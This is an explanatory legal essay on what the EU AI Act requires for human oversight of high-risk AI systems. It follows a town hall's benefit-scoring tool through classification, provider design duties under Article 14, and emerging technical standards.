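# Meaningful human oversight of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

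## The AI Act's high-risk rules and where human oversight fits

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Apart from its bans, its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or helps an authority decide who receives a benefit. Builders of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them while they run (Article 14), and users must assign that oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out (Article 26). Both duties depend on the person looking at a system's result noticing when it is wrong, which no law can guarantee.

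Suppose a town hall gives emergency aid to families, and applications arrive faster than its caseworkers can study them. It buys an AI system that scores each application for eligibility and urgency. A caseworker sees the score next to the file and formally decides whether to grant the aid. The central difficulty in the law on human oversight is whether she really weighs the family's case or just signs off the score.

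### Risk levels and the two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems, which are legal under certain conditions. The third covers systems with only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The Act puts hardly any duties on the remaining systems, which carry minimal risk.

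An AI system's risk level depends on its use, not its technique. A language model that drafts a town hall's newsletter is not high-risk, but the same model becomes high-risk once a company sells it for checking who qualifies for aid. One of the first steps in the checklist on the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page is therefore to establish the "intended purpose", meaning the use, with its context and conditions, that the builder describes in its documentation.

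The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices, toys and lifts are typical cases. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the first six as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, and law enforcement. The other two are migration and the administration of justice.

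The town hall's system falls under the second route. Point 5(a) of Annex III, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services". Two of the draft examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page closely resemble the town hall's system. One assesses claims for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler, and the other ranks applicants for social housing by eligibility and urgency. The Commission treats both as high-risk. Article 6(3) contains an exception for Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision, and providers have an obvious interest in reading it broadly. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on these questions. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*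 (2026) appeared in May, three months late and open to comment.

### Provider, deployer, overseer

The Act divides most of the work between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the town hall is the deployer. A town hall that commissioned its own scoring system and ran it under its own name would be both.

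The caseworkers are neither provider nor deployer. The Act has no single noun for them and refers to the natural persons to whom the deployer assigns human oversight; "overseer" is a convenient short form. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the company and the town hall, not on the overseers. The company designs the screen, while the town hall chooses, trains and schedules the people who use it but cannot redesign it.

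### From requirement to inspection

Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 14(2), human oversight should prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". The caseworker is there to catch problems that remain despite good data, testing and documentation.

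These requirements are broad, and Article 14 sets no minimum time per case or share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that European standards bodies draft them at the Commission's request, and that a provider gets a presumption of conformity if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that finds the oversight design inadequate then has to show why the standard was not enough. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow one must make its own case for compliance.

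The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The Act's text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out two procedures. In the first, "internal control", the provider checks its own work. In the second, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently involve a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven Annex III areas under Article 43, according to SpringLex's unofficial copy of the Act.

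In the town hall's case, the company therefore assesses itself. It then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system, all of which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists as provider duties. Before the system goes on sale, no outsider has to test whether a caseworker can spot a wrong score in practice. Annex I products go through the assessment procedure in their own product law, which also covers the Act's requirements, including human oversight.

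Public control comes mostly afterwards, from national market surveillance authorities. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises the means of enforcement: fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties, complaints from affected people under Article 85, and a right under Article 86 to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, so a town hall may face a smaller financial risk than its supplier. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has exclusive competence, with exceptions, over systems developed by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model. In the text of the Council of the EU (2026), deployers outside that group remain under national supervision, so a town hall would answer to its national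 authority even if a large model developer had built its scoring system.

### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU legislators postponed that date through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026; official text on EUR-Lex). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

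The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. They apply to the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 14 and 26. The legislators attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They did not make the start conditional on those standards being ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

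Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, the test applies to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. If the software company sells its first copy to one town in November 2027, it can keep selling the same unchanged model to other towns in 2028 and 2029, and their caseworkers could work without the Act's oversight safeguards until August 2030. A bank's credit-scoring system of the same age has no final compliance date unless its design changes significantly.

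The 2026 regulation also narrowed the Act's direct application to Annex I products. Components that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For many other products, including medical devices, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent overseers even where the manufacturer's duty to design for oversight came from another law.

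Until December 2027 the town hall has only lighter obligations under the Act, such as the Article 4 duty to support its staff's AI literacy. A family whose application fails before then has to rely mainly on data protection law and national administrative law.

### What the wording is and where it came from

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen" by natural persons. The article does not use two expressions common in discussions of human oversight, "meaningful human intervention" and "mechanical repetition". "Meaningful human intervention" comes from data protection law, where it helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Such intervention must not be "mechanical repetition",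 in which a person adopts the system's output as their own decision without examining the case.

Article 14 concerns whether a system allows people to oversee it, while the data protection phrase concerns what a person did in a given decision. A well-designed system can therefore pass the Article 14 test even when every caseworker clicks "accept" without opening a file.

Human oversight was an ethical principle before it became a legal duty. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, appointed by the Commission, published its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would make oversight a condition for selling high-risk systems. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*,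 analyse that first version, whose Article 14(1) already centred on designing systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively. This requirement stayed almost the same through three years of negotiation, but deployers' duties changed more. The proposal, which called deployers "users", did not expressly require them to assign competent overseers, while Article 26(2) of the final Act does.

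*Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains the reasoning behind the final text. Recitals create no duties, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. This one says that people should be able to ensure that a system works as intended and to address its effects over its whole lifecycle. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, and it should give the overseer enough information to decide whether, when and how to step in. For biometric identification, where a false match can have serious consequences, at least two people must separately confirm the result before the deployer acts on it. But this check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and the recital says that automatically logging each verification could be sufficient. The log could therefore show two confirmations even if neither person had compared the faces.

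Writers on oversight still use three terms from the 2019 guidelines. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the expert group thought was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. A human *on the loop* can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation. A human *in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

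In the town hall, the caseworker who rules on each application is in the loop. A team leader who checks the monthly refusal figures for odd patterns is on the loop. The head of social services, who can suspend the system or stop its use for certain kinds of case, is in command. The law firm article *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) gives another example of on-the-loop oversight, in which a system decides on employees' pay rises and the overseer checks that the results as a whole respect a set level of parity, without examining individual rises.

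Article 14 uses none of the three terms and does not require a human in the loop for every high-risk system. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include one that itself generates the decision on a person's eligibility for social benefits. The Act can therefore permit a benefits system to decide alone while a supervisor monitors it, although data protection law also limits such decisions.

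## Whether a human reviewer takes a system out of the high-risk class

The company that sells the town hall its scoring system could argue that the system isn't high-risk because it only advises, and a caseworker decides every application. If that argument worked, the company would have no duties under Article 14 and the town hall would have none under Article 26, even though those duties are meant to make the caseworker's involvement useful.

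Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to paragraph 70, whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on whether its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. A reviewer does not change that purpose. For example, software that scores families for emergency aid still evaluates their eligibility if someone checks the score. Human oversight is a requirement that the system must meet because it is high-risk.

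Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that perform minor tasks. Under paragraph 71, a provider may describe how people and software divide the work to show that the software's task is minor, but merely requiring a human to take part does not earn the exemption.

Contract wording also does little to take a system out of the high-risk class. On Legal 500's reading of the draft, a limit in the terms of use is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* similarly warns that a disclaimer is not enough where high-risk use is realistic. A clause stating that the town hall's scores are "for guidance only" would presumably be insufficient too.

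Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) emphasises a tool's actual influence on employment decisions, and adds that a formal final decision by a human does not necessarily keep the tool out of the high-risk class. A CV-screening tool's purpose first determines whether it falls under Annex III, and its influence then matters for whether Article 6(3) exempts it.

The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. The Commission extended the consultation on them to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy. It had not adopted them by 20 November, when Legal 500 last reported on them. Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. The Digital Omnibus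 has not made the draft out of date on this point, because its additions to Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave Article 6(3) unchanged.

### Minor tasks and finished work

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets all four in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Recital 53 describes material influence as an effect on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making, "whether human or automated". A system can therefore have material influence even when a person makes the decision.

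Systems that perform narrow procedural tasks qualify for the exemption even if no human checks their output, because they leave the whole assessment to people. The draft's examples include sorting school applications by grade level and filing scanned visa documents into fixed folders. Software that spots incomplete aid forms for the town hall to return could also qualify. The visa tool would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled some as less useful or suggested next steps. An official would still make the decision, but the tool would influence it, for example by affecting which documents the official read.

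A preparatory task comes before the assessment and supplies general material for it. In one of the Commission's public-benefits examples, a tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines could be exempt because it does not analyse the case. Under paragraph 108, a tool that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case goes beyond a preparatory task, because in the Commission's view that output plays a decisive role in the decision. The draft makes no exception for officials who remain free to disagree. The Court of Justice applied a comparable test of decisive influence to credit scores under the GDPR in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Paragraph 108 weakens the supplier's argument more than any other passage, since an eligibility score is an evaluation of the case.

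The condition on improving earlier work requires a person to have finished an activity and reached a result before the system acts on it. The system may then refine the result, but it may not replace it or change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. For example, a tool meets the condition if it puts a caseworker's finished refusal letter into plainer language, but not if it reads her refusal and proposes approval instead.

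The Commission also treats tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work as outside the high-risk class, but its reasoning here is harder to follow. If the caseworker reverses her refusal because the tool flagged a contradiction, the family's legal position changes. The draft leaves open whether that change is attributed to the tool or to her.

### "Proper human review" of a completed assessment

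Only the remaining condition mentions human review. It covers systems that detect patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, and that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Recital 53 gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.

With proper review, the comparison may lead to a different decision, so the software can have a more substantive role here than under the other conditions. The European Commission therefore sets limits. The official must have completed every necessary step of the first assessment. The system may then compare the result with earlier decisions, but it may not infer criteria from them and propose a new assessment. The human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer should consider the system's finding together with the elements of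 the original assessment. Flagging a discrepancy is not enough to support such a review, so the system should also provide information about it.

The draft applies these limits to a system that analyses completed eligibility checks in a public administration for quality assurance and reporting. The system does not propose outcomes for live cases or evaluate staff. The Commission thinks it could be exempt, provided that the original assessor or a quality controller decides, after proper review, whether each discrepancy matters. The draft does not require a second person, so a caseworker could review her own decision.

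In the town hall, such a tool might find that a caseworker has refused aid to a family although similar families usually received it. A message comparing the family's income and household size with those in the earlier cases would seem to fit the condition, but a message recommending a grant would not. The ban on proposals is harder to apply to a message's effect on the caseworker than to its wording, because if the only possible results are grant and refusal, telling her that her refusal is unusual also tells her which result is usual.

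A more serious problem is that the provider assesses the system before the sale, based on the use it intends, while whether a review is proper depends on what happens at the town hall. Once the exemption applies, paragraph 114 confirms that the provider and deployer are both released from their Chapter III obligations, including Articles 14 and 26. Meeting the one condition that depends on the quality of human review therefore removes the Act's main means of ensuring that quality. The draft does not address this, and paragraph 71 even omits the condition when it lists the tasks for which the degree of human involvement can matter.

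### Profiling

A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or performance at work. This definition doesn't depend on human involvement, so a system that profiles applicants remains high-risk however carefully a caseworker reviews its output.

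In the European Commission's recruitment example, a system looks for departures from an employer's earlier hiring patterns and could qualify for the exemption under the condition on patterns. But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the exemption is unavailable, even though the system profiles the recruiters and not the applicants. A customs system that assesses the risk of consignments from container numbers and routes does not profile anyone. A system that only sorts people by age, sex or height, without drawing conclusions about them, does not necessarily profile them either.

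The town hall's scoring system meets none of the conditions for leaving the high-risk class. Scoring goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and it is not preparatory because it evaluates the individual case. The caseworker sees the score before she has assessed anything, so the system also fails the conditions that require finished human work. The system very probably profiles the applicants too, since their eligibility and urgency depend largely on their economic situation. Showing caseworkers the score only after they have decided might well improve their judgement, but the profiling would keep the system in the high-risk class.

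### Systems in several parts

The supplier might instead split the system into modules that separately extract incomes from payslips, retrieve similar past cases, and draft a summary for the caseworker. Each module might look procedural or preparatory on its own. But under paragraph 75 of the draft, they count as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and the exemptions for the separate modules then no longer apply.

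The European Commission extends this rule to agentic systems, which pursue a goal through a series of linked actions, as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The passage does not address human approvals between the steps, but its logic suggests that they are unlikely to take a system out of the high-risk class, because a caseworker who clicks "continue" after each module does not change what the modules jointly produce. A procedural function can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. The payslip module would probably fail that test, because the incomes it extracts go straight into the evaluation.

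A town hall can also take on the provider's duties itself. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or by creating an agent for one, such as sifting CVs. If an official sets up a general chatbot to rank aid applications, the town hall may become responsible for designing the oversight that a supplier would otherwise have designed.

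### The objection from automation bias

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives reasons to doubt Article 6(3)'s assumption that a provider can tell from a system's task how strongly it will influence its users. The paper points out that the Act does not make a design's tendency to encourage automation bias, meaning excessive reliance on automated output, a criterion for high-risk status. The bias appears only in the duties for systems already classed as high-risk. It can be especially influential, according to the paper, where legal structures presuppose a human decision but a machine in fact directs it.

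These points make self-assessment under Article 6(3) look unreliable. The provider, which gains from an exemption, judges its tool before anyone has used it at work. Over-reliance develops later, when the deployer's staff use the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload, tiredness and task complexity among its assumed causes, none of which the provider fully controls. If a tool passes the self-assessment, its provider is also exempt from the Article 14 duty to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The tool that shows officials the relevant legal provisions could steer them towards refusals by always listing the grounds for refusal first, even if every reference were accurate.

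The objection is stronger against the text of Article 6(3) alone than against the Commission's reading of it. The Commission's draft already treats scores, rankings, specific recommendations and labels of usefulness as too influential to qualify for the exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks. It could miss outputs that steer a reviewer through order, emphasis or omission.

Proneness to automation bias would also be hard to use as a classification test. The bias depends partly on users and their working conditions, so the same product might be high-risk in an understaffed office and exempt in a quiet one, and its provider could not know which before selling it.

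The Commission defends the exemption as proportionate. It has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (cited in Laux and Ruschemeier). The legislators meant to reserve the heaviest duties for systems that pose significant risks. Requiring a full conformity assessment for software that files scanned forms would raise its price without protecting any family.

Under Article 6(4), providers that use the exemption must still document their assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. Recital 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes this registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, although the regulation deleted two items from the information that providers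 must enter. National authorities can request the full assessment, but neither the recital nor the draft mentions a right for the town hall, or for a family it turns down, to see it.

An authority that doubts a classification can evaluate the system under Article 80 and require the provider to bring it into compliance. It can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. These powers should deter providers from describing a scoring tool as a filing tool, but they are less likely to reveal an honest misjudgement about how users will behave. Under the draft, the provider describes the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it and why it does not profile anyone, but does not have to test how often users simply follow the tool.

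## What providers must build so that a system can be overseen

Because the town hall's scoring system remains high-risk, its supplier has to design it for oversight before selling it. Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers the whole time the system is in use and expressly includes "human-machine interface tools". For a caseworker, the interface is mostly the screen that shows a score next to a family's file, so the supplier has to make that screen clear as well as make the model accurate.

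Under Article 14(2), oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider can easily foresee that caseworkers in a busy benefits office will sort cases by score and never open the files at the bottom, so it has to consider how the system lists cases as well as how it scores them.

Some risks persist however well the provider meets the other requirements. Suppose a mother lost her job last week, but the system works from last month's payslips. Better training data would not help her, but a caseworker who reads a letter from her can see the problem. If the provider knows that its system regularly misreads one employer's payslips, however, it should fix the system rather than rely on caseworkers to catch the same mistake every time.

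Under Article 14(3), the amount of oversight a system needs depends on its risk, autonomy and context of use, and one factor can require more oversight than another. The town hall's system has little autonomy, since a person decides every application, but a wrong refusal can leave a family without money for food, and the caseworkers are short of time. A provider that considered only autonomy would build in too few oversight measures.

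### Built in, or left to the deployer

The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software could block a refusal until the caseworker has opened the family's income documents, or the provider could specify that a team leader review a sample of refusals every week. In both cases, the provider has to identify the measure before the system goes on the market.

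Article 14(3) allows "either one or both" types of measure, but Article 14(1) requires oversight to be part of the system's design. This suggests that the supplier cannot deliver only a scoring engine and a list of procedures for the town hall to follow, as Article 14(3) alone would allow. The supplier would have a financial reason to do so, because it pays for built-in measures while the town hall pays for the weekly review. The Act does not specify how much a provider may leave to procedures that depend on staff it does not control.

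Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives a more detailed division of work in its guide to human oversight. The guide came out of Spain's pilot "sandbox", in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with the authorities. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it for the Digital Omnibus. Its two worked examples, both invented, are a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes aid amounts for families without resources, which closely resembles the town hall's.

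In AESIA's view, the deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider builds the mechanisms for each level. This division of work suits a commissioned system better than one sold off the shelf. If the town hall later switched from approving each result to letting the software issue refusals by itself, it would need measures that the supplier had identified before the sale. AESIA also advises against that switch. Although Article 14 does not require it, AESIA recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volumes, because harm to fundamental rights is hard to reverse.

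### What the caseworker must be able to see and do

Article 14(4) requires the system to enable overseers to understand and control it and, under point (b), to remain aware of automation bias.

Point (a) covers the system's capacities and limitations, and monitoring for anomalies and unexpected performance. The caseworker needs to know where the score is less reliable, for instance for self-employed parents with irregular incomes. AESIA would also have the interface show aid officials, in plain language, whether the system is following the town's aid policy, how consistently it treats similar families and how accurately it predicts which families end up in social exclusion. Technicians should get the same information in technical form.

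The accuracy figure is hard to produce because a town hall usually learns what happened to the families it helped, who stay in contact with its services, but may never hear again from a family it turned away. Unless someone follows up refusals, the system's reported accuracy could be high even while it wrongly rejects people, and the overseers would see no anomaly.

Point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a probability, a rank or a points total with a cut-off at 60, and a caseworker who confuses these will misjudge the family's case. AESIA suggests giving the general picture before the details, adapting the language to the reader and using counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. For example, if the explanation reads "With the rent included, this family would have scored 74", the caseworker knows to check whether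 the rent is missing. An equally accurate list of the model's most important variables would be less useful to her.

Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker in the town hall must therefore be able to process an application without requesting a score, enter a result that differs from the recommendation, and undo a refusal that has already gone out. If the software freezes a file once it has sent the letter, she can't reverse the refusal when the family phones later to explain.

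Point (e) concerns intervening in the system's operation or halting it in a safe state through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. According to In Principle, the built-in limits of recital 73 should also guarantee that the system responds to human intervention. A benefits system poses no physical danger when it stops, but "safe" still needs a definition. If the head of social services suspends the scoring, applications should stay in the queue in order of arrival, with their legal deadlines visible. It would be unsafe for the stopped system to treat every unscored application as ineligible.

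### The insulin pump

In AESIA's medical example, the system collects a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose of insulin. The patient loads the pump and administers the dose only after a doctor has approved or adjusted it. In AESIA's failure scenario, a faulty device misreads the blood values, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it.

To understand the system, the doctor needs to know the state of the hardware, which the caseworker hardly needs to know. A dose calculated from a false reading looks reasonable next to that reading, so the doctor can catch the error only if the interface also warns of a possible sensor fault or shows that the value has jumped in a way the patient's history does not explain. The caseworker can compare the score with the family's documents or telephone the family.

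The two systems also differ in how people can control them. The town hall can reverse a refusal and pay the arrears, though late payment may not undo an eviction. The doctor can change a dose only before the patient takes it. Stopping the pump system is also dangerous, because someone who depends on insulin cannot wait for a repair. AESIA calls for immediate deactivation in all cases, but this does not rule out a continuity plan for restoring the process. For the pump, a safe state would have to include another way of dosing, such as a schedule that the doctor set in advance.

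AESIA's design also works only if a doctor has time to review each dose. That would not be possible with a pump that adjusted its delivery every few minutes, so its manufacturer would need automatic limits and alarms, with the doctor supervising less directly. Because such a pump is a medical device, equivalent product rules could also apply to it in place of Article 14 if the Commission uses its new power.

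### What "effectively" adds

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a high-risk system *effectively*, but the Act does not define the word. A screen, a manual and a cancel button would allow some oversight, but not necessarily effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose the scoring system has counted a lodger's wages as part of a family's income and recommends refusal. The caseworker may fail to correct the error if any one of the four conditions is missing.

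She lacks *causal power*, the ability to influence the system and its effects, if the recommendation goes straight into a payment order that only the finance department can change. Even if she is alert, sees the mistake and wants to correct it, she can't stop the refusal from going out.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including the system's state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Even with full power to change the result, the caseworker lacks this access if her screen shows only a score of 41. The software made the error when it extracted the wages, and the screen hides that step, so she has no reason to doubt the score.

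Even if the screen shows the lodger's payslip and has a working correction button, the overseer may be too exhausted by the ninetieth file of the afternoon to take in what she is looking at. She then lacks *self-control*, which includes the ability to keep her attention on the task and act autonomously. Sterz and colleagues treat self-control as a separate condition, although losing it can remove the others as well. For example, a person having a seizure can neither follow the system nor intervene.

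If she lacks *fitting intentions*, she notices the lodger's name, knows that the wages do not belong to the family and could correct the file in a minute. She leaves it uncorrected because her manager counts how many files she closes.

The abilities in Article 14(4) match these conditions unevenly. Points (a) and (c) support epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) support causal power. Point (b) has some bearing on self-control, since a person who knows about automation bias may guard against it. Nothing on the list concerns the overseer's intentions, so even a provider that designs well for Article 14 has to assume that they are fitting. Providers can do little about intentions, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to interfaces, suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good ones more likely. In its TechDispatch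 (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, counts fitting intentions among the assumptions behind human oversight.

Overseers' power and knowledge may also depend on each other. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These findings concern how people judged their own role, not how many crashes they prevented, but they still give suppliers a reason not to treat the override function as secondary to the information on the screen.

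The four conditions also show the limits of a checklist. An inspector could confirm that the town hall's system has an explanation panel, an override function and a stop procedure, and all four failures could still occur. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that checklists drawn from Article 14 are simple to use but may miss the Act's broader goal of mitigating risks, and that no list could be exhaustive because each requirement can always become more specific. It is also unclear how often to repeat such a check.

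A provider probably could not show that its design makes effective oversight possible, as Article 14 requires, without having watched some caseworkers use the system. The provider does not have to guarantee that overseers will catch every error.

### Risk management, logs and instructions

Oversight depends on three neighbouring articles. The German technology association VDE, in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system under Article 9. In the example of the lodger's wages, the provider would record the scenario and its consequence, a wrongful refusal. It might then have the system highlight any payslip in a name that does not appear on the application, and test whether caseworkers notice the highlight. Its assessment of the measure goes into the technical documentation,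 which an authority can request.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. AESIA wants the log to contain both the system's proposal and the action the person took. If the software saves only the final decision, the log doesn't show overrides, and the team leader cannot see that caseworkers reject a third of the scores for self-employed parents but almost none of the others. That pattern could point to a fault in the model or to families whose files nobody examines closely, so the team leader would have reason to investigate.

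Under Article 13, the supplier passes on its knowledge of the system to the town hall through the instructions for use. These matter most for the measures that the supplier leaves to the town hall as deployer, because the town hall may have no other way of learning about them. A good instruction often needs a matching design feature. For example, an instruction to "check that income data are current" is of little use if the caseworker cannot tell how old the data behind a score are, so the supplier would have to show the date on the screen.

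### What "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) qualify every item in the list that follows. This qualification makes sense for some systems. If a tool scores one file each time a caseworker asks, she can stop it by not asking, so a stop button would add nothing. More information doesn't always help either, because a caseworker who has to read twelve warnings per file may read none.

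It is less clear whether a provider may leave out a useful but expensive ability. Article 14(3) lists risks, autonomy and context as the criteria for proportionality and does not mention cost. Article 14(4) lists no criteria. A supplier could argue that explaining each score would require a different model and is therefore disproportionate. An authority could answer that the risk to families is decisive, and that a system nobody can interpret is unsuitable for this use.

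The definition by Sterz and colleagues offers one way to settle such disputes. They accept that the necessary level of knowledge or power varies, so the same oversight might be effective in one setting and not in another, but they require all four conditions to be present. Applied to Article 14, this would let a provider explain less where the stakes are low, but never so little that the overseer cannot recognise a wrong output. No court has to adopt this reading, although under it "effectively" would place some limit on "as appropriate and proportionate". In the meantime, the provider makes the first judgement in its own conformity assessment.

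### The standards in late 2026

Technical standards are supposed to narrow this discretion. For some time, the European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single standard, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft). AESIA still described it that way in December 2025, as did VDE in February 2026. The subjects are now in separate parts. The draft of Part 1, which CEN-CENELEC put out for comment in May, covers only logging (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Transparency has moved to Part 2 (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*), and human oversight to Part 3. CEN-CENELEC also put its draft on risk management out for comment in May (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

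| Document | Subject | Related article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, open for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, open for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft, published in Germany in August 2026 |

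Part 1 is still relevant to oversight because it covers both events that help a deployer monitor the system and the continual reassessment of which events to log. For remote biometric identification, it also covers recording who was involved in the review.

DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN's contents list for the draft starts with risk scenarios and the time available to react, which is where the insulin pump and the town hall differ most. It then divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Having a caseworker approve every result before it takes effect, as AESIA recommends, does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

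Other parts of the draft address problems that Article 14 leaves open. The draft sets separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. It also covers overload, cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, testing for automation bias, and limits on residual risk. It sets conditions for measures that the deployer implements. If the final version keeps these conditions strict, providers will find it harder to sell a scoring engine with only a list of procedures for overseeing it.

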